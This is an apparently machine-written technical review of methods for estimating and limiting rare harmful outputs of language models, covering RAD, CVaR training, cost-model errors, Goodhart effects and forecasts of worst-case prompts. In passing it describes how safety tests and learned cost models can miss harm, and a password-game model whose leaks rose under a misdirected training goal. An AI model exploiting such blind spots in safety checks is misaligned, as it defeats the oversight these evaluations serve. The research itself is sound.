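The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the answers counted as harmful. A test for very rare harm needs a judge that wrongly flags answers less often than the model gives harmful ones. A judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

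Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed fewer samples because they used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model that gives harmful ones more often. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings that users will try.

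### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on average cost with a comparison of two cost distributions. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for stochastic dominance, meaning that the trained model's cost should be no higher than a reference model's at any quantile. The reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that Q(0.99) is the level exceeded by the worst 1% of responses. RAD requires:

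∫₀¹ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weights w(q) work as in a spectral risk measure. They can be equal, rise gradually toward the worst outcomes, or apply only to the worst 10%, as in CVaR.

This constraint adds up improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations, so a model can satisfy it while its worst outcomes get worse. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 0, and κ is 10. A new model costs −11 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the model passes, although its average cost has fallen only to −0.89. It would have failed a *Safe RLHF* limit of −10. RAD's equal-weight constraint is therefore weaker than the limit it replaces. Every model that lowers the average cost by at least κ satisfies it, because the sum of the improvements is never smaller than the drop in average cost, but some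 models that satisfy it lower the average by less than κ.

Putting all the weight on the tail doesn't solve this. Suppose the worst 10% of the reference model's responses all have a harm score of 20. In the new model, the worst 1% score 1,000 and the next 9% score 5. The weighted improvement is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. This passes, but CVaR over the worst 10% rises from 20 to 104.5.

Chittepu and colleagues' theorem allows for this. It guarantees a lower risk number only when no quantile with positive weight gets worse, or when any worsening is small enough. They write that the worsening typically approaches zero as training converges, but their main results give only the net difference between improvement and worsening. A designer could fix this by capping the worsening directly, as the dominance limits in finance do.

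The training signal has a similar weakness. Apart from some smoothing, a response gets credit for each improved quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. A response whose cost exceeds all of those quantiles gets no credit, however harmful it is.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the BeaverTails comparisons, using three runs per method. They set κ to 10 for RAD and the limit to −10 for *Safe RLHF*, since the reference model's average cost was about 0. They used the cost model from training to judge which responses were safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, and choose the less harmful response.

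| Model | Safe responses | Against *Safe RLHF* on HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The paper concludes that RAD produces more safe responses than *Safe RLHF*, but only five of RAD's seven versions did so. With CVaR weights, RAD had a lower CVaR over the worst 10% than *Safe RLHF* but a higher average cost, which is the expected tradeoff. Its CVaR was also lower than the reference model's, so the flaw in the constraint did no visible damage at the 10% level.

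RAD calculated its quantiles from two responses per prompt in each batch, and the results include neither the worst 0.1% of costs nor the largest one, so the experiments can't show what happened further out in the tail. They also can't test for displacement, because they include no model trained for helpfulness without a limit on harm.

### Training on the worst responses

CVaR can also serve as the training goal. An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, ranks the sampled responses and learns from the worst of them, at a tail fraction that the developer fixes before training. Liu and colleagues trained one model whose tail fraction ε a user can change afterwards. Its goal is:

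maximize the average over prompts and tail fractions of CVaR(score of the response)

Here CVaR means the average score of the worst fraction ε of responses to one prompt, so higher is better. The score includes the usual penalty for drift. One added network predicts the cutoff score for the worst ε of responses to each prompt, and another adjusts some of the model's parameters to suit the chosen ε.

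The main experiments used a very small model, with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at the levels in between. In the test on harmful requests, the score was the negative of a published cost model's output:

| Model | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
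| Trained for the worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Separate model trained for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones. Training for the worst 10% also gave better results over the worst 80% than training for nearly the whole distribution, so caution in the tail did not appear to worsen broader results in this task.

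A second task provides poor evidence that the training made the tail worse. The model had to complete film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive they were from 0 to 1. Training for the worst 90% raised the average of the worst 80% from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered the average of the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. The two averages after training can't both be right, because the reviews in between would have to average 1.09, which is above the maximum. The scores also varied widely between runs.

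The goal takes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it guards against occasional harmful responses to ordinary prompts but gives no extra weight to a rare prompt that reliably causes harm. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 always produces a response with a harm of 1,000, and all other responses are harmless. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 1 at any tail fraction, whereas CVaR over the worst 10% of all responses pooled together would be 10.

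It also reveals little about rare responses. At the strictest level tested, 10%, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has at most a thousandth of the weight in the average. Liu and colleagues know of no accepted procedure for choosing the level. They recommend that developers restrict users to a tested range, because a user could otherwise deliberately choose a looser level.

### Errors in the learned cost

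Both methods treat the cost model's output as harm. For the tail, this is a poor approximation, partly because annotators only say which of two responses is worse. The standard formula for learning from such comparisons is:

P(annotator judges y worse than y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c(y) − c(y′))))

A cost difference of 5 therefore means annotators pick y as the worse response 99.3% of the time. The difference could be the same whether y is twice as harmful as the other response or 10,000 times as harmful, if nearly everyone can tell which is worse. So a CVaR of these costs isn't the average harm in the tail, even if the cost model has learned the annotators' judgments perfectly.

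Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe further errors in the cost model. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must still mark one as worse, which raises its cost. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The researchers also found that the cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. It classed a refusal as unsafe because it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They argue that a harmful response can likewise pass if it avoids such words.

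Their own cost model learns directly from labels and agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so it also leaves out most differences in severity. Their guarantee covers only the average cost, despite the word "certifiable".

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a cost model detects rare harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the cost model catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, or about 100. Only about 7% of the flagged responses are then harmful. A method that trains on the worst 1% by the cost model's scores would mostly teach the language model to avoid safe responses that were wrongly flagged, and the 2 missed harmful responses wouldn't be in the measured tail.

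Training may also favor outputs that the cost model scores wrongly. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) wrote the measure M as the true goal G plus an error, and studied how the average of G among cases where M exceeds a level m changes as m rises. A higher m represents stronger optimization.

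If the true goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, optimization keeps working. With variances of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, and no correlation between them, about 80% of a very high measured value comes from the true goal. Optimization can fail when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more likely than under a normal distribution. In the paper's example, large errors also tend to occur where the true goal is low. For one choice of parameters, cases with a measured value above m have an average true value close to 1/m² when m is large. Selecting cases with a measured value above 10 therefore gives an average true value of about 0.01, which is worse than the average of 1 from picking cases at random.

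The effect of a heavy-tailed error depends on how the error relates to the goal. In earlier work that Majka and El-Mhamdi cite, the two are independent, and a heavy-tailed error stops the goal from improving beyond some point but doesn't drive it to its minimum. They also cite a proof that the usual penalty for drift may not help when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some policy with little drift has an enormous measured reward but a low true reward.

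These results concern maximizing a measure, so applying them to a cost limit is an inference. A limit puts less pressure on the cost model, because the penalty weight λ stops rising once the average cost is low enough. But training for helpfulness still rewards responses that help a person with harmful aims if the cost model scores them as safe. The strength of this effect depends on the tail of the cost model's errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of such tails in real applications. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find out in advance how much a measure can be optimized before it fails, and that general-purpose systems therefore need a limit on optimization itself. They consider the worst form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, but they base this on theory, not measurement.

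### Forecasting the worst prompts

If a test set is too small to contain the worst prompts, a developer can try to predict how bad they will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using p, the probability that a response to a given prompt shows some unwanted behavior. Even a prompt that doesn't produce the behavior in a test has a p above zero, so a test in which the behavior never appears still contains information about risk.

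The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then plots them against the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line, which the method extends to rarer prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million, and 1 prompt in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Extending the line gives:

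| Share of prompts | Their p is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 6.5% |

Each figure is a VaR of p across prompts, so the forecast estimates how likely the worst prompts are to cause a failure, but not how harmful the failure would be.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

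Small risks can add up across many prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from test sets of 1,000 prompts, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Their tests extend the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand prompts to a billion would take six. They also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but people who want harmful answers will change their prompts as they learn what works.

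### Training a model to fail predictably

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts that were labeled toxic in the dataset. The risk measure was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

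They trace such errors to three causes. The small test set adds noise, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The highest scores also may not follow a straight line. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set is missing a rare kind of prompt. The line then describes only the common kinds, just as losses from hazard A give no sign of hazard B.

Ordinary safety training may not correct this underestimate. Suppose the forecast for the worst risk score is 10 and the true value is 40. If training halves every score, the forecast falls to 5 and the true value to 20. The model is safer, but the forecast is still a quarter of the true value because the shape of the tail hasn't changed.

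Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that the forecast is accurate. At each step, they randomly split many training inputs into a small set that stands in for the test and a large set that stands in for use after release. They fit the line to the small set, compare it with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

Training a model for this goal alone can make it more dangerous. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. When the researchers trained it only to be predictable, with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Here, optimizing a statistic of the tail made the tail worse than before training. The goal rewarded accurate forecasts and didn't penalize leaks, so this isn't a case of a risk limit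 displacing harm. The main version of the method prevents this problem by ignoring any part of an update that works by raising a risk score.

With that safeguard, Schwarzer and Niekum report these results on new inputs:

| | Password game | Gridworld with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Rare dangerous inputs | 0.32% of prompts | 0.15% of layouts |
| Size of the small and large sets | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
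| Reduction in squared forecast error | About 60-fold | 14-fold |
| The same, training only to lower risk or raise reward | Less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

In the password game, the method lowered the worst risk about as much as training directly against leaks did. In the gridworld, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps, it cut the worst loss to less than a third, but ordinary training reduced the forecast error just as much. The new method did better than ordinary training only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold.

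The researchers built both tasks so that the small set usually lacks the dangerous inputs, which makes the original forecast poor and leaves a lot of room for improvement. After an earlier attempt on the toxic prompts from real users ruined the model's replies, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

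The method can't account for a kind of danger missing from both the training inputs and the test. It learns to bring rare inputs into line with common ones by seeing examples of both, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new inputs of the kinds it had trained on. They also prove that two distributions of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme risk scores, so evidence that the test prompts resemble real use overall doesn't validate the forecast.

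The risk score may also miss harm. In the password game, it covered only the first word of the reply, so training could have moved the leaks to later words. The researchers checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word. After training, it leaked the password in none.

### How developers test before release

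Jones and colleagues describe how developers usually test a model before release, citing 2024 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer collects prompts, typically hundreds to thousands, and flags a risk if any response shows the unwanted behavior. A developer who sees no failure in 1,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The test therefore works like a chance constraint with a tail fraction of 0.3%. At a billion prompts a day, that would still allow up to 3 million daily failures.

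Eight of that paper's ten authors worked at Anthropic. The paper presents forecasts as a way to inform release decisions but doesn't describe a rule that a model must satisfy before release. None of the research on *Safe RLHF*, RAD, CVaR training or forecasting reports that a major developer trains or releases its models under a limit on a quantile or on CVaR. Developers may still apply such limits, since these papers study methods rather than company policies.
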